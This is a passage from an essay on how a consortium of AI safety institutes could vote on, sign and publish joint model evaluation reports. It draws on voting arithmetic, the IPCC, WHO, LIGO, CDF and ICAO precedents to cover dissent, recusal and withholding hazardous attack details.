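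Revising until everyone agrees, as physicists do, would take too long because developers replace their models so quickly. A consortium also doesn't need LIGO's checks on notation and style, or a presentation to every member unless someone asks for one. At the end of a CMS review, authors and reviewers read the whole paper together, and the publication committee then freezes the text. That practice is worth keeping, because it might take only an afternoon for a short report on an AI model.

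## Choosing who approves and by what majority

Members will usually have settled their objections by the end of a four-week review, and the signatory can then sign. Sometimes they will still disagree. For example, seven of ten institutes might want a report to include the instructions that got a model to carry out a cyberattack, while three think criminals would use them. The consortium needs to decide in advance whether seven votes are enough, and whether the institute from the developer's own country can vote.

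### When any one member can decide

If all ten institutes hold a copy of the instructions and no rule binds them, any one of them can publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this can lead to harmful publication even when every institute wants only the common good. Each institute estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. Nine may rightly conclude that release would do more harm than good, but the tenth will still publish if it overestimates the benefits enough. The most optimistic institute then decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

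In their model, release has a true value *V*, which is negative if release is harmful. Each member sees *V* plus a random error, and publishes if the sum is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that the error is no larger than *x*, a member wrongly publishes a harmful item with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of *N* members does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *V* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single member would go wrong 16% of the time, but in a group of ten, at least one would go wrong 82% of the time. No member has to be selfish or biased for this to happen, and every extra member makes it more likely.

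If any one member can block publication, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group holds back too much that would have done good. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests several remedies. Members can pool their evidence, which may end the disagreement. A member who still wants to act alone can allow for the curse by assuming that it is the most optimistic member. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero, but one of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation higher. A safety institute that wants to publish alone should therefore ask why nine other competent teams with the same logs have held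 back. Finally, the members can vote and agree to respect the result, even if they privately disagree with it.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has a good historical record. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it may have, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past unilateralists may have been correcting for too much deference.

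The objection seems to hold for disclosing that a finding exists, but not for publishing attack details. Officials who would be embarrassed by a report already have many ways to stop it, so a rule that made it harder to say that a model is dangerous would add to an existing bias against publishing. Governments face no comparable internal pressure to publish working attack code.

### The arithmetic for ten members

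A vote avoids both kinds of curse if the threshold is somewhere in the middle. If each of *n* members votes for release with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least *k* votes is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*. Let each of ten members judge wrongly 10% of the time, so that *q* is 0.1 for a harmful release and 0.9 for a good one. The second and third columns below give the results. The last two columns assume that half the time all ten judge alike, as if one member had voted for everybody.

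| Votes needed | Harmful release passes | Good release passes | Harmful passes, with shared error | Good passes, with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | almost 100% | 38% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 99.8% | 5% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.0009% | 98.7% | 5% | 94% |
| 8 | 0.00004% | 93% | 5% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 35% | 5% | 62% |

If members' errors are independent, a threshold of six votes is nearly ideal. Requiring a seventh changes the result only when exactly six members are in favour, which is 81 times as likely for a good release as for a harmful one. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring a seventh vote is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than 81 times as much damage as blocking a good one.

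Harmful releases pass far more often when members make the same mistakes. If the ten members share a single judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, with a 10% chance of error either way, a six-vote rule passes a harmful release about 5% of the time. That is more than 300 times as often as when their errors are always independent. Even requiring unanimity leaves the rate for harmful releases at about 5%, and it blocks more than a third of the good ones.

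Nobody has measured how often safety institutes misjudge a hazard, so the 10% is only an illustration. But there are good reasons to expect institutes to make the same errors. All ten will usually read logs from one institute, so a fault in its software would mislead them all. Members that cannot run the model may defer to those that can. Governments also advise one another. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so their security advisers may all start from the same classified assessment.

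If those four always voted together and the other six independently, a six-vote rule would pass a harmful release 1.1% of the time. A seven-vote rule would cut this to 0.16%, but would also cut the chance of passing a good release from 95% to 90%. On these figures, requiring a seventh vote is worthwhile if a harmful release does more than about 5.5 times as much damage as blocking a good one. That is very plausible for attack code, which nobody can take back once it is published, but much less plausible for a plain statement that a model can carry out an attack.

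Members can make shared errors slightly less likely by submitting their votes and reasons before they hear anyone else's. This prevents them from following the first confident speaker, but they could still all trust the same faulty log, and probably only a separate replication would expose that mistake.

### Consensus among governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long had governments jointly approve scientific texts. Scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary sentence by sentence, with the scientists there to explain and redraft. The governing principles of the IPCC (2013) call for "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If delegates can't reach it, they explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded.

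The main benefit is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes this as ownership of the content, which is also supposed to make the reports more legitimate. A consortium of safety institutes would gain something similar, because if ten governments had accepted a warning line by line, any of them would find it hard to dismiss later.

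In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries sent to governments with the final versions. All eight had grown, by 17% to 53%. In the summary they knew best, on the impacts of climate change, they counted 886 changes. Scientists made 598 before the approval meeting, largely for clarity and rigour. The 288 made in the meeting focused more on policy relevance and the balance of expert judgement.

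This is fairly reassuring, although the researchers classified the purpose of each change themselves, and some of them had helped produce that summary. Most of the politically sensitive passages they examined stayed in, and several got longer. The findings on global economic impacts, for example, went from 113 words to 259.

However, text was cut where governments could not agree. One summary lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Another lost a box of findings relevant to the central aim of the UN climate convention. Mach and colleagues acknowledge that such cuts may distort a summary.

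Good preparation can help a contested finding get approved. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea of a carbon budget entered the panel's reports, describes opposition to the idea from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil in the line-by-line session of 2013. Those writing the underlying chapter had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared the text with it in mind. The passage on the carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

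It doesn't always work. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that in 2023 Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* relays reports that delegates from countries producing fossil fuels and meat won changes that contradicted the evidence. The summary is supposed to be consistent with the long report, but this does little to stop delegates from leaving something out.

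These cases also show that the voting model leaves out bargaining. If 195 governments each wrongly objected 10% of the time, and every objection were final, a good summary would pass less than once in 800 million attempts. The panel's summaries do pass, because delegates bargain. The veto therefore does harm mainly by causing sentences to be cut or softened, and readers may never know that anyone threatened to block the text.

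Losing text in negotiations would do more harm to a consortium than it does to the IPCC. When delegates strike a figure from a climate summary, readers can still consult the long report it summarizes. A safety institute's report may be only a few pages long, and if one member negotiates the removal of the paragraph on cyberattacks, the public may have no other source for that information.

Consensus can also fail altogether, as it recently has in the IPCC over when to publish. At Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting running to set a timeline for the next three reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after a UN review of climate action in 2028, while other countries want all three in time for it. The impasse has lasted nearly three years,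 according to Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Reuters, 2026). In early December the governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timeline until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Ten institutes would agree more easily than 195 governments. Still, under consensus a member that prefers delay gets it simply by continuing to disagree.

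### A named decision-maker

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the opposite arrangement for declaring international health emergencies. A committee of outside experts advises, and the Director-General decides. In June 2022 the committee considered an outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox. In an informal count, 11 members opposed declaring an emergency and 3 supported it. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's advice not to declare one.

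A month later, reported cases had risen from 3,040 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75. The committee met again but could not reach consensus, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour. Two days later, on 23 July, Tedros declared an emergency anyway. He said at the press conference that the committee advises but does not decide, and that he had acted as a "tie-breaker" (WHO, 2022). His emergencies director, Mike Ryan, added that Tedros was not going against the committee's advice, because it had not reached a consensus.

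The committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency, so a plain majority vote would have blocked the declaration. It was also the first such declaration made without the committee's recommendation under the current rules, which date from 2005. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* reports that some public health experts called the decision "bold".

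The decision was defensible because the rules named the person responsible for it and listed five things he had to consider, of which the committee's advice was only one. He went through all five in public and said how the committee had split when a journalist asked. WHO published the committee's arguments for and against on the same day, so people who disagreed knew who was responsible and what reasoning to challenge.

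A single decision-maker suits a warning, because speed matters and a mistaken alarm can be withdrawn, but is much worse for attack details. Someone who is wrong 10% of the time would release a harmful passage 10% of the time. If release required seven of ten votes, and each voter erred independently at that same rate, the figure would be well under 1%. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately absurd example in which the tallest member of the group decides. This rule removes the unilateralist's curse but leaves the group exposed to the tallest member's mistakes. Ministers can also pressure one official more easily than they can pressure ten, and a signatory on loan from a national institute would lack the independent standing of the head of WHO.

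### Two votes and a signature

Most reports should not need a vote. The management team of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration considers consensus reached when every member either agrees or is willing to set their disagreement aside. If that fails, the team decides by simple majority. This consensus standard is far easier to meet than sentence-by-sentence approval, and consortium members could apply it on day 17 of the review, once the testing institute has revised the draft. They would vote only if a "must change" comment was still unresolved.

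When members do vote, they should vote separately on whether the evidence is sound and whether publishing it is too dangerous. Suppose three of ten members doubt a report's main claim, three others accept the claim but think one paragraph is too dangerous to print, and the remaining four have no objection. A single vote on the whole report would go six to four against it, even though seven members accept the evidence and seven would print the paragraph. A single vote also lets a government defeat an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, and the other members can't tell whether the government really believes that.

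| Question | Who votes | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support this claim at the level stated? | Technical leads who have read the logs | More than half | The report makes a weaker claim that the evidence does support |
| May this attack detail appear in the public version? | Directors of the institutes, after consulting their security agencies | Two-thirds | The detail comes out, and the rest of the report goes ahead |

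Security agencies can legitimately take part in the hazard vote, since they may know which networks are vulnerable. They have no special knowledge of whether a model completed a task in 3 of 10 attempts, so the technical leads should vote on that without instructions. Ministries may still try to instruct the technical leads, which is another reason to collect written explanations with the votes. An American biosecurity board voted only on the hazard question in 2012, when it considered whether two papers about the H5N1 flu virus should be published.

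The two-thirds rule lets any four of ten members block publication of a detail. That is tolerable because a failed vote removes only that detail, and members can vote again once the developer has fixed the flaw. Members should not vote on whether the finding itself is too dangerous to mention. If they think even a one-sentence description would help an attacker, they can treat that sentence as a detail and write a vaguer one.

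Bostrom and colleagues warn that if four voting countries agree to respect the result and a fifth intends to do as it likes, the fifth gains influence over the others and gives up nothing in return. An institute should therefore promise, before it votes on whether to publish a detail, to withhold that detail if the vote goes against publication. It may still say publicly that it disagreed.

They also ask whether people affected by an action should vote on it even if they could not have taken it themselves. This supports giving Kenya's institute a vote on a hazard to hospital networks even though it has never run the model, as long as its staff have read the passage. On technical questions, members should vote only if they have seen the logs, because otherwise they are only repeating another member's opinion.

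The signatory then checks that the report matches the results of both votes, and signs. A signatory who refuses must give written reasons, and two-thirds of the members can override the refusal. Similarly, under the bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the spokesperson gives final approval to results, but the council can remove the spokesperson by a two-thirds vote. LIGO also announces how many people voted, how many abstained and, for council votes, how many could have voted. A consortium should announce the same figures and count only votes cast, so that nobody can defeat a report by staying away. If fewer than six of the ten vote, the signatory decides and the report gives the count.

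### When a member's own company made the model

An institute has a conflict of interest when the model comes from a company in its own country, because its government may want to protect an export or avoid embarrassment. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the member with the conflict stands aside from the decision.

It reduces accuracy only slightly. With nine voters and a two-thirds rule, six votes are enough. If each voter independently errs 10% of the time, as before, a harmful detail would pass 0.006% of the time and a good one 99.2% of the time.

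The political drawback of recusal is much greater, because most of the leading models are American. The United States would have to sit out most of the important votes, and could reasonably object that its institute knows these models best. So recusal should cover only the vote and the signature. The home institute can still test the model, comment on the draft and explain why it considers a passage dangerous. If it makes a hazard objection in writing, the other institutes should have to reply in writing.

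It isn't always clear which member is "home". Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral is French, and both France and the European Union are members of the Network. If every member with a connection stood aside, a vote on a Google model would lose the two most experienced institutes. It seems better to recuse only the country where the parent company has its headquarters and have the others disclose their links.

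The consortium could base its disclosure rules on those of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, which bars its members from joining a competing collaboration. Members who belong to a non-competing one must say so in a database that all members can see, and a panel reviews the entries every year. The consortium's database could list each institute's agreements with AI developers, its government's large contracts for their models, and senior staff who recently worked for a developer.

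Recusal doesn't address the opposite bias, in which a government wants to exaggerate the dangers of a rival's model. Several allies may share that wish. None of the ten members is Chinese, so none would recuse itself from a vote on a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot, and a shared bias could lead them all to make the same error, which voting can't correct. The best protection is the separate vote on evidence, preferably after an institute from a country with less at stake has repeated the test.

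The United States may refuse recusal altogether. The consortium could then let the home institute vote but publish the result with and without its vote, so readers would know if that vote changed the outcome. This is weaker than recusal, but a member that has to explain a decisive vote in public will probably vote more carefully.

The hardest case is a test that only two institutes may see, particularly if one of them and the model are both American. If the American institute recused itself, the other would decide alone. If it didn't, the two would need a rule that either lets one institute release a detail or requires both to agree. If each institute errs independently 10% of the time, the first rule would release a harmful detail 19% of the time, and the second would block a good one 19% of the time. Adding a third voter and requiring two votes for release lowers both error rates to 2.8%.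 The agreement with the developer should therefore name a third institute, from another country, that may read the file without running the model. If the developer refuses, both institutes should have to agree before publishing an attack detail, but either should be able to insist on publishing the finding without it.

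## Recording disagreement without blocking or hiding the report

A vote settles the text of a report, but outvoted institutes may still think the report is wrong. If they cannot say so, they will probably fight harder over each draft, because the draft is their only chance to influence what readers learn. A consortium should therefore let institutes record their dissent where readers can see it, without stopping publication.

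### Taking a name off

The mildest way to disagree with a paper is not to sign it. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's 2018 policy allows members entitled to authorship to ask to have their names removed from a particular paper. The collaboration does not treat this as disagreement with the paper or its science unless the member gives that as the reason. Virgo's rules, edited by Fafone and Passaquieti, let members opt out by emailing two officials but do not define what a missing name means.

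LIGO's rule mainly protects the people who withdraw. Someone may take their name off a paper because they had no time to read it or have a conflict of interest. If colleagues took every absence for a protest, these people would have to explain themselves, and a junior researcher who did object would have to do so in front of the people who write their references.

The rule can hide disagreement from readers. Few would notice one name missing from a list of more than a thousand, and under the rule, those who did could conclude nothing from its absence. If fifty specialists in the method withdrew without giving a reason, the paper would look as solid as one that everybody supported.

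The rule would work even less well for ten safety institutes. If a report listed only nine of them, anyone could see that one was missing, and journalists would ask about it the same day.

### The paper that a third of CDF did not sign

CDF was one of two large experiments at the Tevatron, a particle collider at Fermilab. At the end of October 2008, it posted a puzzling result about muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. In *Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions*, Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008) described a large set of collisions in which at least one muon seemed to start outside the beam pipe, 1.5 cm in radius. They wrote that they could not yet fully explain these events, which they nicknamed "ghosts", and they did not claim to have found a new particle.

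Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008) reports that almost a third of CDF's roughly 600 members, including some entire university groups, kept their names off the paper. Many thought it premature. Mark Lancaster of University College London, who removed his name, called the effect interesting and statistically significant but the analysis "a work in progress". Peter Renton said the Oxford group wanted CDF to finish its studies of ordinary explanations before anyone drew conclusions.

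Other members wanted to go further than the paper did. CDF's internal review had removed some of the original wording about what the ghosts might mean. Within days of the paper's release, the leader of the analysis and six colleagues posted a separate paper proposing three new particles to explain them.

*Fermilab's CDF Result Sparks Rumors of New Physics* (2008) cites the blog of a CDF physicist, Tommaso Dorigo, for the authors' explanation that they were publishing soon because the news had begun to leak. Dorigo later wrote on Science 2.0 that colleagues had left the draft and slides from the review meetings in public web folders. His name is on the paper even though he was sceptical of the result, so a signature was no more reliable than a missing name as a guide to what a member believed.

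Readers eventually got a much better account of the dispute from a journal. Its referees and the authors could not agree, so in June 2010 the *European Physical Journal C* published a short version of the paper with the objections and a response. *Comments and Reply on "Study of multi-muon events"* (Bethke, Aaltonen et al., 2010) sets out both sides. The referees noted that ordinary processes could account for about half of the ghosts, and possibly for all of them. The authors accepted that these processes might explain the number of ghosts but thought they did not explain the pattern. The main ordinary explanation was that lighter particles had decayed into muons in flight. Each such particle has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a muon in the data, so a collision should rarely contain several. Yet the ghosts had about four times as many extra muons as the comparison events.

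A physicist who read this exchange could see what evidence would settle the matter, which a list of missing names could not have shown. But the exchange came more than a year and a half after the paper.

Later tests mostly counted against the ghost muons. D0, the Tevatron's other experiment, looked for muons that started between 1.6 and about 10 cm from the beam. In *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region* (2009), it estimated that they made up 0.4% of its sample, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points, so there may have been none. CDF's excess was about 21% of its sample, although the two teams selected events differently. Dorigo doubted that D0's test was conclusive, because its detector was poor at finding tracks that did not point back to the collision.

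CDF also kept studying the events. *An additional study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions* (Aaltonen, Álvarez González and colleagues, 2011) reported that a better estimate of the ordinary sources still left about 54,000 events unexplained. Lancaster and several Oxford physicists signed that paper. No independent analysis confirmed the signal, and Dorigo, in a later account on Science 2.0, attributes it to CDF's inability to fully understand its muon detector.

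So the CDF members who wanted more checks were probably right, as were the OPERA members who kept their names off the faster-than-light paper in 2011. These two cases are well known partly because the results failed, and people must sometimes have withheld their names from papers that turned out to be correct. Still, it is useful to know that a third of a collaboration will not sign a paper, and most readers of the CDF paper could have learned this only from the press.

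### The right to append a comment

Governments that investigate air accidents together have a stronger rule, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Usually the country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. Before publishing its report, it must send a draft to the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and to any others that took part. ICAO's *Consultation on the draft final report*, a training document, gives them 60 days to comment. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), as amended in September 2024, gives them 30 days, which can become 60 if a country gives notice that it needs more time.

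The lead country must then either change the draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting country wishes, append the comment to the report. IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' and pilots' associations, describes the same duty. A country may append only specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree, not complaints about style. Airlines and manufacturers should also see the draft through their governments. Nobody may circulate it without the lead country's consent.

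This right adds little delay. According to ICAO's manual, of the published final reports on fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2016, only 25% came out within a year and 65% within two. Even the full 60 days would have been a small part of that wait.

Sometimes the disagreement is about a report that never appears. ICAO amended Annex 13 in 2019 so that a lead country cannot block a warning indefinitely by staying silent. If the lead country publishes neither a final report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, another participant can ask it for permission to release information about the safety issues that the investigation has raised. If that participant gets no answer within 30 days, it should coordinate with the other participants and publish.

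### Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Software acting on faulty sensor data had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Ethiopia led the investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the aircraft's manufacturer was American.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the draft paid too little attention to human factors, including how the crew had responded. According to NTSB (2022), the agency commented on a first draft in 2021, found the revision inadequate and sent longer comments. The Ethiopian investigators neither adopted the longer comments nor appended them to the final report, which only linked to an outdated version of the comments. The final text also differed significantly from the last draft the NTSB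 had seen.

The NTSB received the report on 27 December 2022 and took the "unusual step" of publishing its comments on its own website that day. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, had a similar complaint and also released its comments separately. Flightradar24 quotes the BEA as saying that the report's link led to a document without the comments it had finally asked to append. In January 2023 the NTSB (2023) published a second set of comments on several findings in the final report.

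Annex 13 did not get the comments into the report, but it let the Americans and the French point to a right that Ethiopia had failed to honour. That is much easier for a government agency than simply attacking a partner's work. Even so, someone who downloaded only the Ethiopian report would have missed the current objections.

A consortium should print a dissent inside the report rather than link to it, and should show dissenters the report's final text before they finish writing the dissent.

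### Dissent without reasons, and dissent in the minutes

The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens had 27 members when it reported on COVID-19 in June 2025. It found that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals to people. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information the group had requested. The chair, Marietjie Venter, told reporters that the members had not reached consensus. One had resigned that week, and three others had asked for their names to be removed from the report.

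This is more candid than LIGO's rule requires, because the public learned on the day of publication that four people had declined to endorse the report. But the numbers do not show whether the four thought it too hard on the laboratory hypothesis, thought it too easy, or objected to something else. On a subject this political, people were likely to assume a reason that fit what they already believed.

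Under the IPCC's principles, governments can have their scientific and technical disagreements recorded in the document itself, as appropriate, and their disagreements over policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. This division is sensible because readers need to see the technical dispute beside a finding to judge how far to trust it. But a delegate who can get a sentence softened by withholding agreement has little reason to settle for a recorded objection.

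| | Does the reader learn of the dispute? | Is the dissenter protected? | Can dissent delay the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO name removal | Only if the member gives disagreement as the reason | Yes | No |
| CDF paper of 2008 | The press reported the missing names and some reasons | Partly, because many others also stayed off | Not by withholding a signature |
| ICAO appended comments | Yes, with technical reasons, if the lead country complies | No, since each country answers for its own comments | By 30 days, or 60 on request |
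| WHO origins group | The number of dissenters, but not what they objected to | Partly | Not by removing a name |
| IPCC differing views | Technical differences as appropriate, others in the minutes | No, since delegates object in front of other governments | Yes, while governments seek consensus |

ICAO's rule is the best starting point for institutes. Its lack of anonymity matters little for a government body, which should be willing to defend its view in public. Individual staff, however, need something closer to LIGO's protection.

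### When dissent suits the developer

Publishing a dissent can weaken the report it accompanies. Suppose nine institutes report that a model can break into company networks, and the tenth, from the developer's country, attaches a statement doubting the test. The developer's press office will quote the tenth, and so will any government that would rather not act. Even if the nine have better evidence, many people will remember only that the experts disagreed.

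The dispute over Flight 302 was an example, because the agency asking for more attention to the pilots came from Boeing's home country. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the Ethiopian investigators had sent the flight recorders to Paris to keep the work independent of the manufacturer. But the French also thought the report included too little about the crew, and France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. An objection that suits a company can still be sound, and if nobody had published this one, airlines might have missed lessons about training.

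The CDF case only partly supports the usual reply that hidden dissent leaks anyway. The result leaked before publication, but the dissent came out because physicists were free to explain themselves to reporters. Officials at a safety institute have less freedom to do that, so a consortium might keep a disagreement quiet for months. It would probably still come out eventually, through a parliamentary question, a records request or a former employee. The developer could then use it to cast doubt on the finding and accuse the institutes of concealment. That would do more damage than publishing the dissent and a response to it with the original report.

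Publication will still cost the consortium something, and some headlines will be about the quarrel. Three rules would limit the harm:

- The first page gives the balance of opinion on each disputed claim, such as "nine institutes support this finding; one doubts that the model worked without help". A single objection then looks like a single objection.
- A dissent from the developer's home institute, or from one whose government has large contracts with the developer, carries a note of that interest.
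- The dissent has to address the evidence. An institute may argue that a tester's file gave the model a hint. It may not use the space to argue that the model is safe to sell or that regulation would be a mistake.

When a failed vote on the evidence weakens a claim, some institutes may also think that the report now understates the danger. They need the same right to record their dissent, and a developer is much less likely to quote them.

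### Four steps

Most objections should end at the first step below. Day numbers refer to the four-week review calendar, which ends with the signature on day 20.

1. **Comment and written answer.** An institute files a "must change" comment by day 13. By day 14 the testing institute either changes the passage or explains in writing why it will not. Both texts stay in the file.
2. **Appeal to an outside reviewer.** An institute that rejects the answer can ask a reviewer from outside the consortium to look at the disputed claim and the relevant logs. The reviewer gives a written opinion by day 17, and the technical leads read it before they vote. If it is late, they vote without it.
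3. **Dissent statement.** An institute that still disagrees after the vote may write up to 300 words by the end of day 18, signed by its director. The statement identifies the claim, says what is wrong with the evidence and names a test result that would change the institute's mind. The testing institute has until day 19 to reply at the same length. The consortium prints both in the report.
4. **Withdrawal of the institute's name.** Until the signatory signs, an institute may take its name off the report. The report states that it withdrew, and gives the reason if the institute supplies one.

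The outside reviewer considers disputes that an expert can settle by reading, such as whether a log shows a real break-in. Each year, members should agree on a short list of reviewers with no recent ties to a developer. For an unreleased model, the agreement with the developer has to name the reviewer in advance, or the appeal will have to wait for the company's permission. A reviewer's opinion should not bind the voters, because one person can be wrong and ten governments are unlikely to accept a ruling from someone they do not control. Disputes over whether a detail is too dangerous to print should go straight to the directors' vote.

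The 300-word limit is arbitrary, but a short limit forces the dissenting institute to choose its best argument. It must also name a result that would change its mind, which is more important. The CDF exchange was useful because both sides explained what the ordinary explanation would have to account for. An institute that cannot think of a result that would change its mind may be objecting to the conclusion rather than the evidence, and readers will be able to see that.

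Dissent statements must follow the same hazard rules as the report. Otherwise an institute that lost the vote on publishing an attack detail could print it in its dissent. The signatory should remove any detail that members have voted to withhold, and nothing else. If a dissent contains a new detail that worries another institute, the same two-thirds vote applies, and the detail stays out until the directors have voted. If the argument makes no sense without the missing detail, the public version can record that the institute disagrees and which claim it disputes, while the full statement goes to readers who are allowed to see the logs.

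An institute that withdraws its name from the report must not be able to withdraw its data. If Singapore had run half of the tests and could withdraw the results on day 19, it would have a veto. Members should therefore agree before testing starts that the consortium may use everything they contribute, whether or not they sign. The report should say that a withdrawing institute supplied some of the evidence, since its doubts would matter more if they were about its own measurements.

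The consortium can partly keep LIGO's practice of reading nothing into a missing name. An institute might withdraw because a new government has told it to leave joint work, and it may be unable to say so. The report should then record the withdrawal without giving a reason. It should use different wording for an institute that took no part, one that did not reply to the draft and one that disagrees, so that readers can tell them apart.

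None of these steps changes the signing date. The five-day review for urgent reports leaves no time for an appeal or a full statement, so the report can name the dissenting institute and the claim it disputes in one sentence. The consortium can then add the full statement and the reply within five working days of publication.

ICAO's rule on silence is worth copying for cases where an institute objects that nothing has been published. Once a report is overdue on the register, any member that has seen the evidence could ask to publish a short account of the safety issues. If the institute holding the report does not answer within ten working days, the member could publish after consulting the others. ICAO allows 30 days, which would be too long for findings about AI models. The account would still have to follow the hazard rules and respect any date promised to the developer.

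### Staff who disagree with their own institute

An institute's position may hide disagreement among the people who ran the tests. In CDF, entire university groups stayed off the paper, and an outsider cannot tell whether every physicist in those groups wanted to. This problem is worse in a government office, where a director can overrule an analyst and the analyst cannot easily complain to a reporter.

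Joint reports sometimes list individual authors, as the papers on the Network's second and third exercises do. Any of those people should be able to remove their name without giving a reason, and nobody should take the removal for disagreement unless the person says so. LIGO's rule works well here because it protects people whose careers could suffer. The institute's name stays on the report, so readers still know who is responsible for it.

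That alone would leave readers with no sign that the testers disagreed. Brinsa attributes METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed to "most" of the staff who worked on it, and the consortium's report can similarly give a count, such as "five of the seven analysts who read the logs support this claim". A count keeps the two who disagree anonymous and gives readers a better idea of how certain the finding is. If the team has only two or three people, a count would identify the dissenter, so the report should give one figure for all the institutes together.

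The count will be honest only if someone other than the director collects it. Analysts could send their views on each headline claim to the register's keeper, who comes from another member. An analyst who disagrees could add a technical note. The keeper would remove the analyst's name and pass the note to the three reviewers during the comment period, and they would treat it like any other comment and ask for an answer. Reviewers in a small field may still guess who wrote it, so institutes should also promise not to punish anyone for taking part.

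Few governments would let an official sign a public statement against their own institute, and a consortium cannot change employment or official secrets law in ten jurisdictions. An analyst who believes that an institute is suppressing a serious danger will still have to rely on whatever whistleblower protection national law provides. The consortium can reduce the need for whistleblowing by ensuring that someone outside the institute reads the objection before the report is signed.

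## Deciding which details to withhold

The institutes' directors vote on whether a disputed attack detail may appear in a public report. They can't sensibly vote on every prompt and log file, so members need a default for each kind of material. Members also need a way to share withheld details with people who have a use for them.

### The Canadian guidance

In July 2026 the Canadian institute proposed some defaults, which ISED published in a series of posts by Network members. Evaluators should start from maximum transparency, and every report should give at least:

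- the purpose of the test and the uses of the model it covers
- the method, meaning what the testers measured and how
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest, such as a tie to the developer

ISED also describes three kinds of detail that evaluators may have to withhold, including dangerous datasets and adversarial methods. A dataset that tests whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct instructions for building one. Instead of publishing it, evaluators can explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Publishing an adversarial method, such as a jailbreak that works, would show readers how to attack the model.

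The third kind is ordinary test questions, which lose their value if they end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can publish some and keep the rest private as a control. ISED argues that they would have to withhold a large share, because a developer can generate similar training material from the published questions.

Material too sensitive for the public may still be suitable for a smaller audience. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the general public, trusted bodies such as governments and Network members, and developers, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

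This guidance is a good starting point, but it leaves open the hardest judgement, which is how much a detail must help malicious actors before it is withheld. ISED wants public reports to omit every feature of a test that "could assist malicious actors". Almost any fact about a model could help someone a little, so an overcautious official could use that phrase to justify removing almost everything from a report. The guidance also does not settle who decides, or when withheld material should become public. It treats developers as a single audience for all material, although a developer is the best recipient for a working jailbreak and the worst for private test questions.

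### What attackers and defenders gain

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms, including specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can also be hazardous, since merely learning that a nuclear bomb is possible makes other people more likely to succeed in building one. Drawing attention to something already public can do harm too, because a warning can shorten an attacker's long search for the most effective method.

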